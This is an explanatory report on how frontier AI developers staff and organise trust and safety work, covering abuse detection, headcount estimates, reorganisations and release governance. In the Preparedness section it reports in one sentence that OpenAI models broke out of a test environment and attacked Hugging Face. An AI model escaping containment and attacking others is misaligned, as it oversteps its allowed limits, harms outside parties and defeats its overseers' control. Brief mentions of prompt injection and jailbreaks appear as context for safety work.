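# Staffing and resourcing of trust and safety teams at frontier AI developers

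## What trust and safety teams at AI developers do

Trust and safety is the work of writing rules for the use of a product, detecting violations and acting on them. Social media companies and online marketplaces have employed people to do this for years. Frontier developers, the companies that train and offer the most capable general-purpose AI models, now do too. They are concerned with people misusing chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude to commit fraud, hack, produce child abuse material, work on weapons or cause other harm.

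At Anthropic, a team called Safeguards does most of the trust and safety work. It combines specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). OpenAI divides the work among several groups. Its job advertisement *Technical Abuse Investigator* describes an Intelligence and Investigations team, and another, *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst*, describes a team that handles urgent cases around the clock.

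It is hard to tell whether trust and safety teams have enough staff. Companies publish few staff numbers, and a headcount means little without knowing which parts of the job need a person and which are already automated.

### One account, from rule to appeal

In June 2025, OpenAI closed a ChatGPT account. Police allege that its owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) outlines the case. The account's history is unusually public, and it includes most of the stages of trust and safety work that OpenAI and Anthropic describe.

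Trust and safety work starts with a usage policy. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, users may lose access if they use its services for threats, terrorism, violence, weapons development or other prohibited purposes. Anthropic's Safeguards team designs its usage policy, which the company revises every year. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) combined rules on deceptive campaigns that had been spread across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. By then, Anthropic had seen state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to help run networks of fake accounts, so its misuse investigators were in effect supplying material to its policy writers.

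Threat modelling means working out who might misuse a model, how, and with what result. Anthropic's staff consider physical, psychological, economic and societal harm and harm to a person's autonomy, and they weigh how likely and how widespread each misuse would be. Outside specialists in terrorism, radicalization, child safety and mental health help them identify areas of concern. Staff then check the model's answers to difficult prompts in those areas against the policy.

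Trust and safety teams test models before release. Anthropic tests Claude on clear policy violations, ambiguous requests and long conversations. Other models grade the answers, and people check the grading. The results can change a product. While testing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found that spammers could use it to produce and distribute more spam. Before launch, the company built new detection methods and added a way to turn the tool off for suspicious accounts.

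Once a model is on sale, its training is supposed to make it refuse harmful requests. Developers also run classifiers, automated models that label a prompt, an output or an account as likely to break a rule. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude. Several can run at once, each detecting one type of harm, and together they have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. When a classifier flags a likely request for malware, for example, the system can give Claude extra instructions to steer the answer, and in a narrow set of cases it can block the answer. Both companies detect known images of child sexual abuse with hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an upload with a database of fingerprints.

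Some misuse is visible only across many interactions. Anthropic therefore summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries for each account, which can expose an influence operation even when each request looks innocent on its own.

OpenAI's automated system flagged the Tumbler Ridge account after the user had described scenes of gun violence over several days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. The account then went to human review. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), reviewers read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time, under restrictions on how much user data they can open. They can dismiss the case, find a violation, or escalate it to someone more senior or more specialised.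 OpenAI says it uses human reviewers at this stage because automated systems can detect a worrying signal but miss the intent behind it.

The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police, according to a letter from O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, to Canada's AI minister. They banned the user for breaking the rules. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it, The Decoder reported. O'Leary says OpenAI made no referral because it saw no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold at the time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

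On the public record, the software found the account and a fair number of people looked at it. The weak point was the threshold or the judgement of those who applied it, so more reviewers would probably not have changed the outcome. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria to allow for users who never specify a target, a means and a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the same account. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* pointed out that the company's later general description of its process omits the case. Nearly everything known about how these teams work comes from the companies themselves.

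A ban is the most severe of several enforcement measures. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company may also warn a user or throttle, limit or suspend access. OpenAI has added milder automatic measures in recent months. ChatGPT now suspends an account for 24 hours after attempts to get material that sexualizes children, and Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that it will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence. OpenAI also has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company discovered the Tumbler Ridge suspect's second account only after her name became public.

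Investigators handle larger cases and look for the people behind a group of accounts. In August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations. The operation's scams included romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police calls, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Anthropic's investigators compare unusual spikes in account activity with normal use, and they monitor hacker forums and messaging platforms for signs of abuse that classifiers missed.

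Trust and safety teams refer a few cases to the authorities. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others, and it made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Both companies report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports.

The last stage is appeal. A banned Claude user can log in and fill out a form, and the Safeguards team may review the case again. Roughly one appeal in ten succeeded in the first half of 2026, based on counts in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*. Anthropic's help page *Safeguards warnings and appeals* warns of slower replies than normal because of a recent launch and a rise in email. The notice is a small sign, and one of the few visible to outsiders, that demand exceeds the available staff.

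### Which steps need people, and what kind

Software screens content first because there is too much for any staff to read, and the better it screens, the less staff have to review. OpenAI's new classifier for child sexual abuse material gives each unfamiliar image a score to guide human reviewers. In early tests with partner companies, it flagged 48% fewer images while catching the same number of abusive ones, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026).

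Anthropic has advertised for machine-learning engineers to train models that detect harmful behaviour, and for engineers to work on the surrounding monitoring systems, which can act automatically or pass cases to analysts. In Dublin, OpenAI's *User Safety & Risk Operations Analyst, Global Response* sets up human labelling of examples and the handling of user reports, appeals and escalations. OpenAI places the post in its customer support organization and asks for at least five years' experience in trust and safety or a similar field.

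OpenAI's Global Safety Response Operations team handles urgent cases. Its analysts work rotating shifts, including nights and holidays, and need to interpret policy and law under time pressure while looking at material that may be violent or sexual. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or a little over four full-time staff, before allowing for holidays or illness.

Much of an investigator's job at OpenAI is searching large datasets for signs of abuse that nobody has reported. The company wants deep expertise in at least two areas from a list that includes terrorism, fraud, child exploitation, encryption and data science. Candidates should also have five years' experience investigating abuse and be able to write database queries and small programs that help their colleagues get more done.

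Anthropic also divides its enforcement analysts by type of harm. In July 2026 it advertised separately for a *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026), a *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Integrity & Authenticity* (2026) and a *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Access Controls & Identity* (2026). The advertisements show only that Anthropic wanted to fill these posts, but the specialisation suggests that the analysts cannot easily stand in for one another. A large team could therefore have nobody on duty overnight who can tell whether a recipe for an explosive would work.

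### Neighbouring work

Strictly speaking, misuse work deals with users who want to cause harm or break the rules. Several groups at an AI company that do other work also have "safety" or "security" in their names. Alignment researchers study models that act wrongly without a user asking them to. Information security staff protect the company's systems, including the files that contain its models, from intruders. Dangerous-capability testers measure what a model could help someone do, for instance with a pathogen, whether or not anybody has tried. Product policy staff decide what the product should offer its ordinary customers.

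In practice, trust and safety teams overlap with those working on dangerous capabilities and alignment. Anthropic's Safeguards team works with government and industry partners to test how much Claude would help someone with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its engineers look for "unwanted model behaviors" as well as forbidden uses. They also report patterns of abuse to researchers, who train the next model to resist them, and this brings the engineers' work close to alignment. Integrity Institute's *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?*, written when GPT-4 was new, counts alignment itself as integrity work, the institute's term for trust and safety.

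Trust and safety work also overlaps with security. OpenAI's list of useful expertise for investigators includes prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read, and distillation, the copying of a model by training another on its outputs. Anthropic's help pages under *Safeguards* cover software vulnerabilities, police requests, age checks and crisis helplines. Some product policy decisions are both safeguards and customer-service matters. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in June 2026 to tell users when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns.

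Two companies with identical staff could report very different trust and safety headcounts. For example, a biologist who writes test questions about pathogens might count as Safeguards staff at one company and research staff at the other.

### How the work differs from social media moderation

Much of the work would be familiar to a content moderator. According to *Transparency & content moderation*, OpenAI removes forum posts, restricts custom chatbots in its public store and blocks the sharing of some content. The Integrity Institute's interviewees, who included OpenAI's head of trust and safety at the time, described the same trade-offs and adversarial users that platform teams deal with.

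The largest difference from trust and safety work at social networks is privacy. A post on a social network has an audience that can complain about it. A conversation with a chatbot usually has one human participant, and someone using it for fraud will not report it. Victims may report the scam message that reaches them, but they seldom know which model wrote it. OpenAI and Anthropic take user reports, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) lists these reports and automated detection as the two main ways of finding abuse in the features that the EU law covers. For private chats, developers must rely mostly on automated detection, and a case that the classifiers miss may leave no trace that anyone outside the company could notice. Privacy also limits the staff, who cannot browse conversations freely to find out what they are missing. Anthropic partly addresses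 this with a tool that groups conversations into broad topics, which lets analysts see trends in use while protecting users' privacy.

Unlike most social networks, an AI developer's product writes the text that users receive, so the developer can stop some harm before it exists. When a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, the model refused, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI still needed investigators, because the same user had asked for edits to status reports on a wider set of covert operations and someone had to piece together what those requests meant. But an AI developer puts some of the effort that a platform would spend on taking down posts into working with the people who train the model, and removing an answer is too late anyway once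 a user has copied it.

Harm on a social network tends to grow with the number of people who see a post, but a capable model may privately give a single user help that once required an expert in malware or pathogens. A low overall rate of violations is therefore only mildly reassuring. The same knowledge also has legitimate uses, so blocking it outright would hinder legitimate work. Allowing those uses can involve checking users' professional credentials, which content moderators rarely have to do. Anthropic runs verification programs through which security professionals and life scientists can apply for access with adjusted safeguards, and it tells users that being blocked does not by itself mean they broke a rule.

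### When the developer does not run the model

All the steps after release depend on the developer seeing what users do, and it sees less when they reach the model through other companies. Anthropic's policy applies to people who use Claude through cloud providers, resellers and other firms' products, but the company describes its image-matching only for its own products. It warns developers who build on Claude based on violations across their whole account, which may contain traffic from a great many end users.

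When a developer releases a model with open weights, it publishes the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. The developer doesn't receive these users' prompts, and it has no conversations to review, no accounts to suspend and nothing to pass to the police. It can forbid harmful uses in a licence, but it has no routine way of finding out who ignores it.

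A developer that publishes a model's weights can still do safety work before release. It can filter the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and test it. OpenAI, for example, filters child sexual abuse material out of its training data, according to its *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). The refusals are less secure than in a hosted product because a user who has the weights can retrain the model to drop them. If testers find a flaw after publication, the developer can release a corrected version but cannot recall the copies already in circulation.

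Other companies may host an open model for paying customers, and they can monitor and ban those customers if they employ people to do it. The original developer has this work only on services it runs itself. A small enforcement team at a developer of open models may therefore reflect how it distributes them more than how much it cares about misuse. Hiring more reviewers would not give the developer more conversations to review.

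## How many people do this work

No frontier developer regularly publishes how many people it employs to deal with misuse. The best public figure is about 200 people at OpenAI, which a board member gave in court in May 2026, but it covers much more than trust and safety. The other numbers come from a columnist, a former employee, job advertisements and an outsider who went through company websites. For OpenAI alone, the highest count is about thirteen times the lowest, mainly because the counts cover different jobs.

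### OpenAI's 200

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later started its competitor xAI, sued OpenAI for straying from its original mission. A jury rejected the claim in May 2026. During the trial Zico Kolter, the board member who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, testified that about 200 people work on safety at the company, according to The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. TechYes carries the same live-blog post under the byline of the reporter Hayden Field. Kolter named these groups:

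- safety systems, which works on guardrails and evaluations
- preparedness, which deals with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's procedure for managing severe risks from its models
- alignment, which helps train models to act in line with human values
- model policy, which writes the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave
- other teams that focus on investigations

Kolter was testifying in court and was in a position to know, which makes this better evidence than any other count of a developer's safety staff. But the figure is a round number from a reporter's short summary. The post gives no breakdown by group and doesn't specify whether the 200 include contractors or people who spend only part of their time on safety. Kolter also had some reason to count generously, because he sits on the board of the company that Musk was suing and had to discuss safety teams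 that OpenAI had closed in the same testimony.

Of the groups on the list, only the investigators clearly do trust and safety work. Safety systems staff build guardrails, some of which protect against misuse, and preparedness staff study dangers that include misuse. Alignment and model policy staff mostly work on how a model behaves with all users. The number of the 200 who deal with misuse must therefore be lower, perhaps much lower.

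But Kolter's count may leave out some of OpenAI's trust and safety staff. The Dublin analysts who handle user reports and appeals belong to the company's customer support organization, which is not among the groups he named. If he left them out and there are many of them, the total for trust and safety could exceed 200.

OpenAI had approximately 4,500 employees in March 2026, according to the Intelligibberish blog post *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), so 200 safety staff would have been about 4.4% of the company. OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 employees by the end of the year, with the new hires going mainly into product development, engineering, research and sales. At that size, the safety share would fall to 2.5% unless the company added safety staff, and it would need about 355 of them to stay at 4.4%.

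### Why other counts of OpenAI are far lower

In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI that April, told Fortune (2024) that the number of staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the company had fallen from about 30 to about 16. AGI means AI about as capable as a person across most tasks. Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products.

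An independent estimate from September 2025 reached a similar number by using an AI research tool to find organisations that work on AI safety, visiting their websites and estimating the staff of each. It put OpenAI at 15 full-time equivalents (units of one person working full time) in technical safety research and 10 in governance. The technical research included some work on misuse, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules.

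These figures count different groups of people, so they don't show how OpenAI's safety staff changed over time. Kokotajlo counted people who worked on the dangers of a future, more capable AI, and the 2025 estimate covered mostly researchers. Kolter's total also included people who evaluate products, write rules for models and investigate users. The staff almost certainly did not halve in 2024 and then grow thirteenfold by May 2026, as a direct comparison would suggest.

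Kokotajlo's two numbers are more useful when compared with each other, because he used the same definition for both dates. They support his claim that OpenAI lost a large part of that group within months. However, he was a critic of the company and no longer worked there when he gave the second number.

Reorganisations also make safety staff harder to count. OpenAI dissolved its AGI readiness team and its superalignment team, which was supposed to find ways of controlling AI more capable than people. Intelligibberish reported that the company also disbanded a Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Kolter testified that other teams now do some of the research of the first two teams. A count by team name would show the loss of a whole team even if most of its members had moved to other teams. A company could also raise its safety headcount without hiring anyone, by moving the engineers who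 build its spam filters into a department with "safety" in its name.

The estimates also use different units. Fifteen full-time equivalents could be 15 people working full-time on safety or 30 people spending half their time on it. Kolter gave a headcount, so the full-time equivalent is lower if many of those people have other duties.

None of these numbers is a good estimate of how many people handle fraud or weapons requests on ChatGPT. Taking 15 or 16 as the size of "OpenAI's safety team" leaves out nearly everyone who might review a flagged account, while using 200 includes many people who never will.

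### Olson's tally of four developers

The most widely repeated figure for the industry comes from *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a 2026 column by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, Olson counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%.

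The division is correct, but 373 is more precise than the underlying estimate allows. Olson called her work "a rough estimate", and Mentat notes that she did not disclose her method. Her "safety" staff might include all or only some of these groups: alignment researchers, policy staff, people who attack models to find weaknesses, and trust and safety staff. Adding or removing one group could change the total substantially.

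Mentat also gives roughly 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI. If both are part of Olson's total, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 safety staff between them. The independent estimate from 2025 had 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, so either Olson counted more than researchers or both groups had grown very fast. Yet 170 seems low for two companies if it includes everyone who writes usage rules, builds classifiers, reviews accounts and investigates abuse. The total probably leaves out many misuse staff, but nobody can check without knowing Olson's method.

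The figure of 200 for OpenAI also appears in Mentat's summary and Kolter's testimony. This is weak confirmation at best, since both may come from the same company estimate.

Pooling the four companies also hides how much they differ. As Mentat points out, the 3.4% average overstates xAI's share, because its two or three safety staff would be a tiny fraction of any workforce in the thousands. The percentage also falls whenever a company hires salespeople, even if all its safety staff stay. The tally is reasonable evidence that developers give a low single-digit share of their jobs to roles that outsiders recognise as safety, but it is poor evidence about trust and safety in particular.

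### Anthropic, xAI and the technology giants

Anthropic has described the work of its Safeguards team in detail but has not said publicly how many people are on it. The nearest available figure is for vacancies: in July 2026 the company was looking for 32 specialists to prevent the use of its models for nuclear weapons, explosives, cybercrime and financial fraud, according to OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse*, an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor. Although the headline uses "Hires", the text uses "is hiring", so the 32 cannot be added to a count of existing staff.

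xAI's reported safety team of two or three people would be the smallest at any of the four developers. Mentat repeats the number without a date, a named source or a definition. The number can hardly include the moderators of X, the social network that xAI bought in 2025.

A lawsuit by Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, is consistent with the company giving safety low priority. Kim joined in 2024, soon rose to a leadership position and tried to put guardrails on Grok, xAI's chatbot. He alleges that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected safety mechanisms even though Musk expected proper testing, and fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, gives no team size. The allegations make a very small safety team more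 plausible, but they are one side of a court case, and xAI did not immediately respond to Reuters.

There is no reliable public count of the people who handle misuse of Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot or Meta's AI assistant. The 2025 estimate included 10 governance staff at Google DeepMind, in addition to its 30 researchers, and five people in Meta's group for the alignment and safety of superintelligence, but these figures don't measure enforcement staffing.

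A count would be harder to make at these companies because they already had large departments for abuse and security before they sold chatbots, and one employee may cover several products. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that Google DeepMind's job advertisements reveal little about selling Gemini because Google's existing sales organisation handles it. A count of DeepMind's own safety staff probably similarly misses people doing safety work elsewhere in Google.

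SpaceX, xAI's parent, planned to list its shares in June 2026, and Anthropic has also filed for a listing. Companies usually state their total workforce in share filings but seldom break it down by team. None of the safety headcounts above is known to come from either company's filing, or from the company survey of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers. Mentat reports that the institute gave all four of Olson's companies poor grades for existential safety, but those grades don't measure staffing.

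The public counts, with their very different contents, are these:

| Developer | Count | Date | What it covers | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 200 people | May 2026 | Safety systems, preparedness, alignment, model policy, investigations | Kolter's testimony, via The Verge Today |
| OpenAI | About 16 people, down from about 30 | August 2024 | AGI safety | Kokotajlo, in Fortune |
| OpenAI | 15 full-time equivalents | September 2025 | Technical safety research | Independent estimate |
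| Anthropic | 40 full-time equivalents | September 2025 | Technical safety research | Independent estimate |
| Anthropic | 32 vacancies | July 2026 | Preventing misuse | OECD summary |
| Google DeepMind | 30 full-time equivalents | September 2025 | Technical safety research | Independent estimate |
| Meta | 5 full-time equivalents | September 2025 | Superintelligence alignment and safety | Independent estimate |
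| xAI | Two or three people | Undated | "Safety team", undefined | Unnamed reports, via Mentat |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI | About 373 people | March 2026 | Full-time safety staff, undefined | Olson's tally, via Mentat |

### What job advertisements can show

Companies publish few headcounts, so outsiders often turn to their careers pages. Denain and Hutcheson, who collected job advertisements from the leading developers in early March 2026, warn that these describe jobs a company wants to fill and are not firm evidence of its current staffing. A team with 20 open roles could be large and growing, or it might not exist yet. One advertisement can lead to one hire, ten hires or none.

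The significance of Anthropic's 32 vacancies therefore depends on the size of the team. Filling them would roughly double a team of 30, but might barely replace the people who leave a team of 300 in a year. The vacancies do show that in July 2026 Anthropic wanted more people for this work than it had, which could reflect ambition or a shortage.

Job advertisements are better at showing where a company wants to grow. Over the year to March 2026, the share of open roles in sales and related work rose from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI, becoming the largest category at both. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Denain and Hutcheson give no separate share for safety or enforcement, so their data cannot show whether recruitment of safeguards staff kept up with sales recruitment. Classifying the roles on the same careers pages at two dates would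 answer this, but only for vacancies.

The number of safety openings also needs to be compared with the total number of openings. OpenAI had 21 open roles for chip development, which Denain and Hutcheson put at 3% of its listings, so it must have been advertising about 700 jobs. With that many listings, it would be easy to find a few dozen safety posts and overestimate their significance.

Some workers never appear on a developer's careers page. xAI advertised 27 jobs in human data, which includes labelling examples for AI training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind advertised no jobs specifically for human labellers, and Denain and Hutcheson note that other developers tend to outsource this work or keep the hiring less visible. Moderation and case review can also go to contractors, so a company with few vacancies may have more people reading flagged material than one with many.

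The text of a job advertisement is often more informative than the number of advertisements. Denain and Hutcheson used OpenAI's job advertisements, including one for a camera software engineer, to infer that it was developing a portable device with a camera. OpenAI's advertisement for analysts who work nights and holidays is similarly good evidence that it wants round-the-clock cover for urgent cases, but the number of analysts on each shift is unknown.

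### Six million users per person

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Based on Kolter's figure of 200 people working on safety, given four months earlier, that is 6 million users per safety worker. This ratio is of little use for judging whether the staff can cope.

OpenAI's ratio of 6 million users per staff member makes the task look harder than it is in some ways. Software does the first screening, and most users never do anything that a reviewer needs to see. A usage rule or a classifier also covers every user, so a company whose users double does not need twice as many policy writers. If Kolter left out support staff and contractors, the ratio also understates how many people share the work.

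In other ways the ratio understates the workload. Many of the 200 do not handle users' cases. If, hypothetically, only a quarter did, there would be 24 million users for each of them. Weekly users are also a crude measure of activity, since one person may ask for a recipe while another runs a program that sends thousands of requests. One user of the second kind can give an investigator weeks of work.

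The number of reviewers a company needs depends on how many cases reach them and how long each case takes. Suppose a case takes 20 minutes and a reviewer spends 40 hours a week on nothing else. With 1.2 billion weekly users, the need for staff would be:

| Share of users with a case for review each week | Cases per week | Full-time reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,200 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12,000 | 100 |
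| 1 in 10,000 | 120,000 | 1,000 |

These rates are made up, but they show that the number of users alone is a poor guide to how many reviewers a company needs. With the same 1.2 billion users, OpenAI might need 10 reviewers or 1,000. In early tests, OpenAI's new classifier reduced the number of flagged images by 48%. If better screening cut cases by the same percentage, the middle row would fall from 100 reviewers to 52.

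A team of 100 reviewers who each work 40 hours a week has only about 24 on duty at any time if their shifts are spread evenly around the clock, seven days a week. Those 24 have to cover every language and every type of harm.

OpenAI made a little over two police referrals a day in the third quarter of 2026. A small team could handle this last stage of the process, but the public does not know how many cases reviewers had to read to find the ones that were referred.

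## Where the teams sit and what they can decide

Two safety teams of the same size can have very different amounts of influence. Much depends on whom the team reports to, whether it can delay a release, whether one team sees every kind of risk, and how long people stay, none of which a headcount shows. OpenAI reorganized its safety work in the summer of 2026, apparently without laying anyone off, and in September it withheld a new model that had done badly in safety tests.

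### A central team or specialists everywhere

A developer can gather its safety staff in one central team or place them as specialists inside the teams that build models and products. Anthropic's Safeguards team is close to the central type, since it includes policy writers, enforcement analysts, investigators and engineers. Dave Willner, the head of OpenAI's trust and safety division, stepped down in July 2023. By December, OpenAI had stopped looking for a successor and was replacing the division with three teams, according to TechYes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023), which relays reporting by The Information. Safety Systems would work on deploying models safely, Superalignment on AI more intelligent than people, and Preparedness on assessing the dangers of new models.

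None of those descriptions mentions reviewing accounts or banning users, but in February 2025 OpenAI (2025) described "platform safety teams" that write the usage policies, monitor how people use the models, take enforcement action and report what they learn to the teams working on the models. The Dublin analysts who handle appeals belong to customer support. OpenAI's misuse work is therefore spread across several parts of the company, and a manager who wants to know everything it has learned about romance scams, for example, may have to ask each of them.

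The main advantage of a central team is that it can connect different kinds of abuse by the same user. If someone asks for malware one day and fake invoices the next, a cyber specialist and a fraud specialist may each see a minor case, while a person who sees both requests may see a serious one. A central team can also move people to whichever kind of abuse is growing. Its staff can more easily ask for a delay because their promotions don't depend on a manager whose own success depends on shipping the product.

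Specialists inside a product team hear about a new feature early, when it is still easy to change. They also know the product better than a reviewer who first sees it a week before launch. A central team can be formally independent and still spend its time reviewing finished products, each of which it must either approve or be blamed for delaying.

Faster releases strengthen the case for placing specialists with product teams early. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in July 2026 that release cycles "have come down greatly", according to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter critical of the company's reorganisation. With only weeks between models, there is little time to fix a problem that testers find at the end. But specialists who work alongside a product team every day may adopt its deadlines as their own. Each team also has few of them,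 so one resignation can leave a product with nobody who understands how people abuse it.

Which arrangement works better depends on how often safety staff and their colleagues disagree about what to do. They usually agree. An engineer who learns that a classifier misses a common scam will probably want to fix it, and sitting nearby helps with that sort of work. Independence matters more on the rare occasions when safety staff want to stop something the rest of the company wants to sell. A company could try to get both proximity and independence by placing specialists in product teams and having a central head of safety decide their pay and promotion, although the specialists would then have two bosses.

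### OpenAI's reorganisation

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one leader. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems for two years, was leaving after the change, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026), which draws on a Wired report. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Glaese reports to Chen, as aidatumpoint pointed out, so a warning from Jain would normally pass through two executives who also run research before it reached the chief executive.

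Chen gave the usual reason for placing specialists early. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* quotes Chen as wanting safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay or block a product. Both sides could be right, since safety staff might influence many more small decisions but lose more of the large arguments. According to The Next Web, the reorganisation was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

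The Preparedness team's later history is disputed. Its job was to assess whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe and to design ways of containing them. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risks and for cyberattacks, according to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), an article based on the newspaper's report. OpenAI called this streamlining before its stock market listing. The change came weeks after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers to share.

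OpenAI rejected the account. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said. The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement (AI that helps build better AI). They all reported to Jain, whom the spokesperson called the head of safety. The Next Web added this reply to Constantin's article and conceded that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

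Both accounts say that specialists in each subject do the work, and Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether those specialists still form a team. This matters because in a team, somebody has the time and the duty to compare results across subjects, such as biology and cyber, and to notice a danger that involves more than one. The Hugging Face attack, for example, involved both hacking and models doing what nobody had asked them to do. If the subject leads share only a boss, Jain has to make those comparisons while also running the rest of safety.

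Coordination was a large part of the Preparedness team's original job. In the 2023 trial version of its framework for severe risks, OpenAI wanted the team to collect proposed countermeasures from the safety, security and policy research teams and to manage safety drills. This arrangement had loosened before the summer of 2026. In 2025, a spokesperson described preparedness work as spread over several teams. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that December that OpenAI was looking for a head of preparedness within Safety Systems to develop threat models, run evaluations and set risk thresholds. Engadget noted in July 2026 that the company still had a head of preparedness. The Financial Times may therefore have reported the end of a gradual change, or OpenAI may be right that the change was smaller than it sounded.

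Job titles can matter legally as well. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet American and European rules, lists the head of preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it. If a reorganisation abolishes a post like that, someone else has to take over its duties, or the written procedure will no longer match the company's structure.

On either account of the Preparedness dispute, OpenAI's safety headcount could have stayed the same. If a team of ten joins three other safety teams, a company with about 200 safety staff still has about 200. When OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team early in 2026, the team's seven employees moved to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The company lost the only group whose purpose was to promote its mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. It is hard to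 tell whether this made anyone less safe, but no staffing figure would have shown the change.

### Who can stop a release

On paper, OpenAI's safety staff have only an advisory role in releasing models. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, they send a model's test results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, before a release. The panel judges whether the model has reached a defined level of dangerous capability and whether the planned safeguards are good enough. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and may do so without the panel, so the panel cannot, in OpenAI's word, "filibuster".

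The same leaders appoint the panel's members for one-year terms, choose its chair and decide on resources for the work. If a member objects to too many launches, the leaders can simply not reappoint them. OpenAI also asked the panel to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". That is sensible advice for a busy company, but it puts some pressure on the panel to avoid asking for long delays.

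The framework limits what the chief executive may approve. A model that significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm has "High" capability and must have sufficient safeguards before release. A model that could create a new kind of danger has "Critical" capability and needs sufficient safeguards during development too. The chief executive can accept whatever risk remains, but the board can reverse that decision, and Kolter's committee can demand reports.

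OpenAI's directors must consider only its mission when they make decisions about safety and security. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained this concession when OpenAI restructured, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group. OpenAI has also brought Paul Christiano, who led its alignment research until 2021, onto the OpenAI Foundation's board. The directors still need staff to gather information for them. Fortune (2025) quotes one of OpenAI's sharpest critics as "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's group, particularly if it could hire staff.

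Most trust and safety work falls outside this procedure. The 2025 framework tracks biological and chemical dangers, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI handles influence operations through its usage rules and misuse investigations. The framework does not list fraud, so an investigator who thinks a new feature will help scammers has to persuade colleagues some other way. The framework may have changed since, because OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

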